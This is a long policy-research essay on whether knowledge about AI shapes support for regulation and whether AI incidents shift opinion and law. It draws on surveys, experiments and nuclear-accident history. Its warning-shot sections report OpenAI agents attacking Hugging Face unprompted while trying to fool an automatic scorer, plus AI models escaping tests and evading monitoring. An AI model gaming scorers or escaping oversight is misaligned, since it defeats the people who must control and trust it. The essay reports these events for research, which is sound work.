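Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, with people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for governments was 8.6 points stronger. Its preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, even though education and income were each linked to firmer agreement that AI needs regulation. Elite respondents may put less weight on safety because they expect to gain more from new technology or are less afraid of losing their jobs to it. Most lawmakers are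 well educated and well paid, so this group may be a better guide to their views than the public as a whole.

### What the quiz measured

To get full marks, people had to answer three multiple-choice questions correctly. The first asked them to pick the AI application from a list containing face recognition, a fuel-injected engine, a USB stick and an electric pencil sharpener. The second asked them to pick the company that develops AI from Anthropic, the shipping firm Maersk, the mining company Rio Tinto and the insurer Allianz. The third asked for a feared consequence of AI. The right answer was deepfakes (convincing fake videos), and one wrong answer was a reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles. About 23% of people got all three right.

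These questions test whether someone has heard of AI products, companies and dangers, not whether they understand how a trained model works. A person who follows business news could get full marks and still think, as 45% of people in the Searchlight survey did, that chatbots look up exact answers. A programmer who had never heard of Anthropic would count as having low knowledge.

Anyone who answers the deepfake question correctly has probably also heard a warning about AI, so some of the link between knowledge and support for regulation may exist only because people who have heard warnings want rules.

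Careless answering could also create a link between knowledge and support for regulation. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, which told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a question that seemed to be about news. Many of them probably skimmed one long question, but in most online surveys a few people click at random. Random clicks on a seven-point scale average 4, well below this survey's average of 5.28, and random clickers almost never get three quiz questions right.

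Suppose 10 of every 100 respondents click at random, and support for regulation averages 5.5 among the other 90, whatever they know about AI. If 27 of those 90 get full marks, the high-knowledge group averages 5.5. The low-knowledge group contains the other 63 careful respondents and the 10 random clickers, so it averages about 5.3. The gap of 0.2 is close to the real gap of 0.257, even though knowledge doesn't change anyone's opinion in this example.

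Lundgren and Tallberg repeated their analysis of the paired proposals with only the attentive people, and the results barely changed. That check doesn't cover the link between quiz scores and general support for regulation, and they had not specified their analysis of that link in advance.

### Looking for information about AI

In Germany, learning about AI seems to have been almost unrelated to wanting it regulated. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal.

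They built a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows join answers that help predict one another, with a table of probabilities behind each answer. For example, it gives someone with no interest in AI a 7% chance of having heard of the EU's plans, and someone with a very strong interest a 40% chance. Researchers can fix one answer and see how the probabilities of all the others change.

In this network, 30% of people who had searched for information about AI had heard of the EU's plans, compared with 20% of people who had not. Searching accounted for 15.8% of the variation in awareness of the plans, but for 0.0% of the variation in support for legal limits on AI. Interest in AI accounted for 70% of the variation in awareness and only 0.5% of the variation in support. (These shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%.)

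Support depended more on what people thought of the EU's plans. Of those who thought the plans were not strict enough, 93% wanted legal limits, compared with 73% of those who thought they were too strict. News coverage also seemed to matter, as 92% of people who had recently seen or heard something about AI in the media wanted limits, compared with 82% of those who had not. News stories are often about something that went wrong, while people who search for information may only want to know how to use a chatbot.

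The study probably understates any effect of knowledge. About 90% of the sample wanted legal limits, which left little variation for knowledge or anything else to explain. The question also allowed only yes or no, so a person who wanted labels on AI-generated pictures gave the same answer as one who wanted a ban. The study also can't show whether worried people are more likely to seek out information, because Cremaschi and colleagues built the network on the assumption that exposure to information can affect attitudes but not the reverse.

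### Users and experts

People who use AI a lot are slightly less likely to want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* reports that in a US survey in June and July 2026, 71% of non-users, 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In February and March, the figures were 67%, 70% and 60%.

Heavy users weren't hostile to regulation. In the summer survey, 6% of them said the government had done too much, compared with 13% of non-users, and 29% said it had done about the right amount, compared with 15% of non-users.

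People who use AI more may also trust AI companies more. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a poll that asked Americans whose judgement on AI regulation they would trust more, an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress. Overall, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose the chief executive, and 40% weren't sure. Among daily AI users, the share choosing Congress was also 34%, but 44% chose the chief executive and far fewer were unsure.

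This is weak evidence about knowledge, because using AI is a poor sign of understanding it. In the Searchlight survey, regular users were no more likely than other people to choose word prediction as the explanation of how AI produces answers. Familiarity doesn't remove worry either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a 2026 survey in which worry was not limited to people who avoid AI. In that survey, 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation.

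People with technical training are a better comparison. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) compares spring 2021 survey responses from 3,524 US adults and 425 students who had just finished a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech. Most of the students already worked in computing. On a five-point scale, the students' support for using AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's, but the two groups' support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points. The students' support for "careful management" of AI, which could include rules that companies set for themselves, was 0.28 points higher than the public's.

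Technical knowledge may still affect support for regulation, even though the students' average support was similar to the public's. The students were also more egalitarian, less individualistic and more liberal than the public, and people like that often favour government regulation for reasons unrelated to AI. Their values could have raised their support while their training lowered it by a similar amount. The survey was also done before ChatGPT, when few members of the public had knowingly used a language model.

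The students' opinions did vary much more than the public's from one use of AI to another, which matters for reactions to incidents. They strongly favoured AI in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars but were wary of it in weapons and in predicting crime, while the public gave fairly similar answers for every use. A better-informed public might want about as much regulation as it does now, but for different uses of AI.

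### Wanting to use AI and wanting rules for it

In an online sample of 301 people, 64% predicted that those who know the most about AI would be the keenest to use it. When researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company, all of them said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, by Tully, Longoni and Appel, mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. In one of its seven studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how far they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not using it at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Ratings were half a point lower for every ten extra correct answers.

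Tully and colleagues think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and awe seems to make people want to use it. For example, predicting whether a joke is funny appears to require a sense of humour. Someone who knows that a model can find patterns in thousands of old jokes will be less amazed when it succeeds.

The researchers tested this idea with 1,006 people. Some rated tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion column, and others rated related tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. People with lower AI literacy scores were more willing to give AI the tasks that seem to need human qualities, and people with higher scores were more willing to give it the other tasks. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people's literacy already differed before the study and they could also have differed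 in other ways.

Poorly informed people are keener on AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean they want fewer rules for it. In another of the studies, with 1,000 people, lower scorers were both more willing to use AI and more afraid of it. Each extra correct answer was associated with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale, which covered worries such as AI turning against humans or making them obsolete.

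Willingness to use AI differs from support for regulating it. When people decide whether to use a chatbot, they mostly weigh what it will do for them. Rules also protect people who never chose to deal with an AI system, such as job applicants rejected by a hiring tool. Someone can therefore use AI and still want it regulated, just as someone who drives to work every day can want lower speed limits. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey, people who expected to benefit from AI were more likely to support its use, but expected benefit did little to explain their views on how to govern it.

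Tully and colleagues used much longer tests than Lundgren and Tallberg did, but their 25-question test mixed technical ideas with good practice, legal requirements and where companies use AI. Someone could do well on such a broad test without the narrower knowledge that reactions to incidents depend on, such as whether engineers can find the cause of a failure, whether a repair will last and which other systems share the fault. Careless answering is a risk in these studies too. In the undergraduate study, 42% of students failed the attention check, and failing was related to test scores, although the main result held when the researchers excluded those students.

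### Why informed people might want more rules

Learning more about AI could raise support for regulation by making people aware of risks. Someone who learns that a trained model may fail again after a repair has a reason to want regular testing. The people Li and colleagues surveyed often missed faults that began with developers' choices about data and design, so there are risks they could learn about. But the better-informed people in Tully and colleagues' studies were less afraid of AI. Knowledge could still raise support for regulation if it reduces the fear of a robot revolt while increasing concern about badly tested software.

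Knowledge could also reduce support by calming people. Lundgren and Tallberg's figure of 0.257 would leave out this effect because it compares people who saw AI as equally risky, so it does not predict what would happen if schools taught more about AI. Suppose a course persuades 20 in every 100 people to see AI as mainly an opportunity rather than mainly a risk. If the survey's figures are causal, this change would lower average support by about 0.13 points (0.2 × 0.634). The course would still raise support by 0.257 points in other ways, for a net rise of about 0.13. If it reassured 50 in every 100 people, the reduction would be about 0.32 points, and support would fall by about 0.06 overall.

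The third possibility is that knowledge has no effect on support for regulation, and that education and interest lead people both to learn about AI and to favour regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for education, but not for interest in AI or politics. They also used only three levels of education, the highest covering everything from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate. Interest could matter because someone who reads the news every day will learn the names of AI companies and also hear arguments for regulating them.

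Indifference to AI may affect support for regulation as much as interest does. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support was lowest among people who placed AI exactly halfway between a risk and an opportunity. They scored 0.212 points lower than people who saw it as an opportunity. In the German network, support was also lower among people with no interest in AI who had seen nothing about it in the media. Such people may have no view on AI, or they may choose the middle answer to most questions, and they would probably also do badly on a quiz about AI.

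This third explanation seems most likely to account for much of the link. It doesn't assume anything about what people learn, and it fits both the small difference on the quiz and the large one for education. The main evidence against it is that interest in AI hardly predicted support in Germany, but 90% of people there agreed, which left little variation for any factor to predict.

Trends over time can't distinguish between these explanations. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream Public Opinion Shifts* includes a chart titled "As Americans Learn More, They Are Growing More Concerned". The chart shows that concern rose between 2020 and 2026, but it doesn't measure what anyone learned. AI changed a great deal in those years, so people could have become more worried without understanding it any better.

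### Whether knowledge divides people

The deficit model predicts that as people learn more science, their views of a risk will move closer to experts' views. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this with climate change, which most climate scientists consider a serious danger. About 1,500 US adults answered questions on basic science and numerical reasoning, then rated the risk from climate change.

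People with higher scores were slightly less worried overall. Worry rose a little with scores among people with egalitarian and community-minded values, but fell among people who valued hierarchy and individual freedom. The gap between the two groups was widest among people who knew the most science.

Kahan argues that people use their knowledge and reasoning skills to defend what their group believes, because their own opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with their group can lose them the respect of friends and colleagues. The study is evidence against the simple deficit model, but it doesn't prove that teaching people more polarizes them. It compared people who already differed in how much they knew, and its questions covered science in general rather than how the climate works.

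AI would follow the same pattern only if opinions about it became a sign of which group someone belongs to. In the United States this has happened only in part. Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but the parties differed widely in how much they trusted the country to regulate it. In the Annenberg survey from summer 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. The president was a Republican, so some of that gap may reflect opinions of the government more than opinions of AI.

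Elsewhere the divide is smaller. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link between left–right politics and support for regulation across their seven countries. In Germany, 94% of people intending to vote for the left wanted legal limits, compared with 88% of those intending to vote for the right. Voting intention was directly linked to support among people who saw risks in AI, but not among people who saw opportunities. So if AI comes to seem more dangerous, opinions about regulating it could become more political.

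A survey that reports only averages could miss a partisan split in how knowledge relates to support for regulation. Suppose well-informed Democrats are 6 points more likely than other Democrats to want stricter rules, and well-informed Republicans are 6 points less likely than other Republicans. If the parties are the same size, the differences cancel out and knowledge appears to make no difference.

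### A trial that could settle the question

Surveys can't show whether knowing more about AI changes support for regulation, because respondents chose how much to learn. To test this, researchers would have to run a trial that randomly assigns what each participant learns.

Chen and colleagues did this with their short videos on language models, but they measured beliefs and feelings about AI, not views on regulation. In a survey reported by the University of Maryland (2025), majorities of both Republicans and Democrats were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet they still favoured five proposals for regulating AI that Congress was considering. To find out whether the argument changed any minds, researchers would need to compare these people with others who had not heard it. The respondents also heard an argument about innovation, which is quite different from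 a lesson on how AI works.

A better trial would first record people's politics, their beliefs about how AI works and their views on several specific rules. A random half would then get a lesson on trained models, covering why a model may fail without a faulty line of code, why a repair may not last and which other systems might fail in the same way. The other half would get an equally long lesson on something unrelated. Everyone would then take a test to check what they had learned, since people learned nothing measurable from some of the lessons on language models that Lincroft and colleagues describe.

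A week later, everyone would read a news report about a hospital computer that wrongly cancelled 200 appointments. Half of each group, chosen at random, would read that the computer runs a conventional program and that engineers have found and corrected the mistake. The other half would read that it runs a trained model and that nobody can say why it cancelled the appointments. People would then say whether they wanted a single inspection, compulsory yearly testing or a ban, with the cost of each stated.

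If misunderstanding distorts reactions, the lesson should change how differently people respond to the two reports. People who took the lesson should support yearly testing more than people who didn't after reading about the trained model's failure, but not after reading about the conventional program's. If they wanted more testing in both cases, the lesson would only have made them more worried about computers. If the lesson made no difference in either case, even though the test showed that people had understood it, that would be strong evidence against the claim that misunderstanding distorts reactions. Comparing Republicans with Democrats would show whether the lesson had widened the gap between their views.

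Such a trial would need a fairly large sample. If answers varied as much as they did in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, about 630 people in each of two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.257 points. Detecting a difference of that size in the lesson's effect between the two reports would take about 1,260 people in each of four groups, or around 5,000 in all. That is roughly a third of the number Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

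There are too few national legislators for a trial of this size, and many would refuse to take a test. Researchers could instead recruit local councillors and legislative staff, and after the trial offer the lesson to the half who did not receive it.

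## Do incidents change opinion and law?

A trial could show how people respond to an invented failure at a hospital, but real incidents compete with other news, and many people never hear about them. Even so, some people who worry about AI hope that a small disaster will convince people where years of argument have not. They call this a warning shot, meaning an AI incident that does limited harm but could alert people to a much larger danger.

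### The warning shot argument

The argument has five steps: an incident happens before any catastrophe, people notice it, they read it as evidence of a larger danger, they demand action, and governments act well. The whole sequence can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If each of the last four steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, an incident will lead to a good law only about 41% of the time.

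Early writers on AI risk often feared that a dangerous AI system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so nobody would get a warning. The Hugging Face attack makes that less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a second warning. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot and perhaps the last clear one. The agents put their effort into fooling an automatic scorer, and later agents might put the same effort into hiding from people.

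The main objection concerns the third step. Critics say that people who have no idea how AI could go badly wrong won't recognise a warning and will usually be confused instead. Suppose agents built on the same model delete patient records at five hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another a software update and a third an employee. By the time investigators find the common cause, reporters have moved on to other stories, and the next deletion seems routine. On this view, an incident will serve as a warning only if campaigners have explained the danger beforehand.

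Some people replied after July 2026 that regulation does not require a disaster. They argued that concern about AI was already growing, and that job losses could create pressure for rules even if no system escaped. They also expected politicians to act once they realised that AI could kill them too, just as governments took nuclear weapons seriously before any had exploded. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because the United States first responded to the possibility of nuclear weapons by building them.

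*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a blog post from August 2026, accepts that incidents need explaining but puts more weight on who explains them. It lists several earlier incidents that changed little. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude model to do 80–90% of the work in several break-ins. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Over the following winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including some about victims of domestic violence.

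The theft in Mexico did far more direct harm than the attack on Hugging Face but got much less coverage. The post suggests that the Hugging Face attack drew attention because it made a good story and because OpenAI itself stressed its importance. Anthropic, by contrast, had described an earlier escape by one of its models deep inside a 244-page document. But the Hugging Face attack also had more signal value for anyone worried about losing control of AI, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to carry it out, while a person directed the attack in Mexico.

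### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The record of nuclear accidents is longer. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. On average, people living nearby received less radiation than they would from a chest X-ray.

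In a 1977 poll by CBS News and The New York Times, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants. In April 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, 46% did. Some of that fall may have come before the accident, since the polls were almost two years apart. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had also opened 12 days before the accident. Other polls showed support recovering a little within months, but opposition grew again in the early 1980s and became the majority view.

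A presidential commission blamed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident on poor training, confusing control rooms and complacency at both the company and the regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors for about a year, then required better training, clearer instruments and emergency plans. These rules dealt with the causes of the accident. Utilities had already cut their orders from more than 20 reactors a year in the early 1970s to fewer than five a year from 1975, so the decline began before the accident that people sometimes blame for ending the construction of new plants.

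Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the cooling water before they noticed the problem. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that other operators might make the same mistake, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The people who understood the first incident couldn't get anyone to act on it.

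In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Later that month, CBS News found that 43% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants, down from 57% in 2008. Gallup asked a different question and found that 57% favoured nuclear energy both just before the accident and a year later. Either the drop faded within a year or it reflected other changes since 2008.

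Gallup's figure did fall to 44% in 2016, but Gallup linked the drop to low energy prices. Someone who had seen only the 2011 and 2016 figures could easily have blamed Fukushima instead.

Opinion in Japan moved more slowly and much further. Soon after the accident, 44% of people there wanted their country to rely less on nuclear power, and a year later 70% did, according to Pew Research Center. Over that year, people read about evacuations, contaminated food and failures by the company and its regulator, so polls taken in the first few weeks would have missed most of the shift.

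Governments responded very differently to the Fukushima accident. Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, had extended the lives of the country's reactors only months earlier. Within days of the accident she ordered the oldest to shut, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The United States ordered its plants to install extra backup equipment and approved new reactors in Georgia less than a year after the accident. Japan shut all its reactors for checks, set up a regulator separate from the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and began restarting plants in 2015.

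Germany's decision to close nuclear plants may have been an overreaction. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power and polluted the air. They found that this harm far outweighed the benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste. Merkel had trained as a physicist, so ignorance on her part is a poor explanation for the decision. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power since the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and a state election was due two weeks after Fukushima.

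### Focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some disasters change policy and others don't. In *After Disaster* (1997), he describes a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and it mainly affects one area or group. The public and policymakers also learn of it at almost the same time, so companies and officials have little chance to agree on an account before their critics hear the news.

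Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that a disaster could put a problem on the agenda without changing the law. Change was more likely when organised groups were ready to explain the event and promote a proposal. Congress had argued since the mid-1970s about who should pay for oil spills. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska, and environmental groups campaigned with pictures of dying seabirds. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the spill.

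The Three Mile Island accident left no such pictures, and lawmakers could cite it for or against nuclear power. Opponents said it proved that reactors were dangerous, while supporters said it proved that the safety systems worked, because the reactor building had held in almost all the radiation.

The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits Birkland's description. It was sudden, and it suggested that worse could follow. But the direct victim was a company that few people outside computing had heard of, and there was nothing to photograph. OpenAI also knew about its agents' role before the public did and gave the first account of that role.

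### Opinion before and after July 2026

News reports in September 2026 gave the impression that the summer's incidents had alarmed Americans, with headlines such as Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

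A high poll figure in September can be attributed to an incident only if a pollster asked the same question shortly before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. The table compares answers to repeated questions from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Quinnipiac figures come from Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

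| Pollster | Answer | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% (2025) | 52% (22–28 June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (16 June–19 July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (16 June–19 July 2026) |
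| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (24–27 September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Would oppose a new data centre in their community | 65% (March 2026) | 72% (24–27 September 2026) |

Pew published its figures in August but finished interviewing more than three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, and Annenberg finished two days before it. The largest jump in Pew's figures, from 38% to 52%, came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Gallup's two surveys were a year apart, so the rise it found could have many causes.

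Quinnipiac's broader question, the remaining measure, shows no increase between March and September. The figure fell by 2 points, and the September poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the March poll was about as precise, the margin for the difference is about 5 points, so the fall could be sampling error. The larger change came earlier, when the figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

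Opposition to data centres did grow by more than the margin of error. But in Annenberg's surveys it had already risen by 12 points before anyone outside OpenAI knew who had attacked Hugging Face. The 7-point rise that Quinnipiac measured could also have happened entirely before then. Data centres were also in the news because many people blamed them for rising electricity bills and candidates from both parties were campaigning against them.

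Jobs were another worry. In Gallup's survey, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year. A Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up *The Terminator*. His answer to a poll that asked only whether AI worried him would not show which of these he meant.

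Comparing results from different pollsters can even reverse the apparent trend. YouGov (2026) found in May 2026 that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and the Associated Press poll in October put the figure at 64%. The drop is more likely due to a difference in wording, answer options or sampling than to people feeling reassured after a summer in which AI systems escaped from tests.

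Average opinion can also stay the same while groups move in opposite directions. In the Rutgers survey, overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46% between late 2024 and summer 2026, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

The attack may still have had an effect. In both polls, Quinnipiac asked about harm from AI in daily life, and someone could become more afraid of runaway AI without expecting more of that harm. The September question about human survival is closer to what the attack might have changed, but the reports of the poll give no earlier figure for comparison.

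### How to isolate one incident

Researchers can measure an event's effect on opinion more reliably when it happens unexpectedly in the middle of a survey. If the people interviewed just before and just after the event are similar, a sudden difference in their answers probably comes from the event, because slow influences such as worry about jobs will hardly change overnight.

This design assumes that the people interviewed before and after the event are alike, and that nothing else relevant happens at the same time. Researchers can check the first assumption by comparing the groups' ages, education and politics. They can also repeat the analysis as if the event had happened a week earlier. If opinion seems to jump then too, something other than the event is affecting the answers.

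The Rutgers survey ran from 5 July to 1 August. If its 5,154 interviews were spread evenly, about 2,900 took place before OpenAI's announcement and 2,200 on that day or later. Comparing groups of that size could reveal a shift of about 4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The comparison would be imperfect, because early respondents to an online survey may differ from late ones. Hugging Face had also announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit, and Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents soon after OpenAI's announcement.

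With continuous polling, researchers would not have to rely on luck to have data from both before and after an incident. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that asks American adults every day whether they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026 it had questioned 8,551 people over 766 days, or about 11 a day. Daily polling is good for dating a change in opinion, but this sample is too small to detect a slight one. Comparing the two weeks before an event with the two weeks after would reveal a shift only if it was about 16 points or more. Comparing ten weeks on each side would reveal a shift of about 7 points, but many other things that could affect opinion would have happened in that time.

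Even a perfect survey would show little change in overall opinion after an incident that few people had heard about. If a quarter of the public read about an attack and 10% of those readers changed their minds in the same direction, opinion would move by 2.5 points.

### Experiments with messages

Experiments avoid the problem of competing news because researchers decide who reads what. In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned US adults to read a mock news article about AI's benefits, one about its risks, or only a short definition of AI. They analysed answers from 3,036 people. Both articles were a little over 400 words long and covered the same subjects, such as jobs, health care and education.

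Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. Compared with people who read only the definition, readers of the risk article expected AI's effects on society to be 0.80 points worse, and their support for federal regulation was 0.21 points higher. The benefits article made people 0.40 points more hopeful but did not reduce their support for regulation.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found a similar pattern among 2,142 Americans, who answered on scales from −100 to 100. A short text about AI's energy use lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on the environment by 29.4 points and raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points. A positive text raised their opinion of AI's environmental effect by 20.5 points, but its effect on support for regulation was too small to distinguish from chance. The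 results were almost the same whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist.

The negative messages shifted beliefs by 13% of the measurement scale in the first experiment and 15% in the second, but shifted support for regulation by only about 3% of its scale in each. People seem to learn bad news about AI much more readily than they change their minds about regulation, so the fourth step of the warning shot argument looks weaker than the third.

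These results probably overstate how much a news story changes opinion. Participants had to read the text, answered straight afterwards and heard no opposing view. In the first experiment, the researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They did not apply this filter to people who read only the definition, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they had read. But neither experiment described an incident. A real attack might persuade people more than a list of possible harms, and several incidents in a row might have a larger effect than one.

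The opinion research firm Engagious tested focus groups' reactions to the Hugging Face attack in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In late July, the message argued that AI poses a catastrophic risk, citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

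In August Engagious replaced those warnings with a simple account of the attack. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and says participants now treated catastrophic risk as real rather than far-fetched. Many were horrified, and most had not heard of the attack before the session, which took place weeks after OpenAI's announcement. This supports the critics' point that people may not notice an incident at all. But a few minutes of explanation after the event seemed to be enough, which counts against their claim that people need long preparation.

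The evidence is limited. Engagious does not report the number of participants or any scores, and it had no comparison group that heard a different message at the same time. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for example by replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Participants mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the August script had referred to Hollywood, which may have prompted them.

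Participants in the July groups had supported six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So the story of the attack made a frightening future more believable to people who may already have wanted similar rules.

### From attention to law

Officials noticed the attack faster than most of the public. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its records of the incident. In letters quoted in *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the subcommittee's leaders questioned how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its tests, and the attorneys general complained of a lack of "reasonable controls or oversight".

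Both letters treated the attack mainly as negligence. Keeping the records would also help investigators explain the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's records could not show whether other companies' models might do the same.

In late September President Donald Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary measures in place of new federal rules. According to Claims Journal, these included safety assessments by outside organisations and stricter internal controls. Such measures could have helped in July, when OpenAI was not using its own monitoring software on the tests, but a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. The day after the agreement, Quinnipiac reported that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 74% did not trust the people who run them.

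Public demand for rules already existed, however. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), which covers the February and March survey, reports that even among people who expected AI to have a very positive impact, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate it. If most voters already wanted more regulation and did not get it, a few extra points of support would probably not have changed the outcome. An incident may matter more by getting officials' attention, as *WarGames* got Reagan's, or by giving them grounds to investigate.

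A July 2026 bill on shutting down AI systems would have addressed only part of what went wrong. OpenAI could already stop its tests, but its staff learned of the attack too late. A shutdown power would be more useful if a company refused to act, or if agents had copied themselves to computers the company did not control.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can proceed without Congress passing a new law. It can also force a company to hand over documents, which may provide a better explanation than a voluntary report. But a case can take years, and a ruling about one company's precautions may give others little guidance on what they should do.

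### How well informed local officials feel

Few surveys have asked lawmakers what they know about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*. 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. The officials rated themselves, so these figures measure confidence rather than knowledge.

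Although officials felt uninformed, the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

This was a much larger change than the one in Annenberg's question about regulation in 2026, and it did not follow a disaster. ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys, and many people had tried it. Other events that year could also have contributed, as Hatz and colleagues acknowledge, but the timing matches the jump in public concern that Pew recorded between 2022 and 2023. Using an AI system may have changed more minds than reading about one that had escaped.

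More than half of the officials (57%) thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so many of them had little reason to learn about it. An incident could force them to make such decisions quickly. For example, if a county hospital's AI agent deletes patient records, the county board may have to decide within days whether to switch the agent off, and its members may have to rely on the company that sold it to explain what happened.
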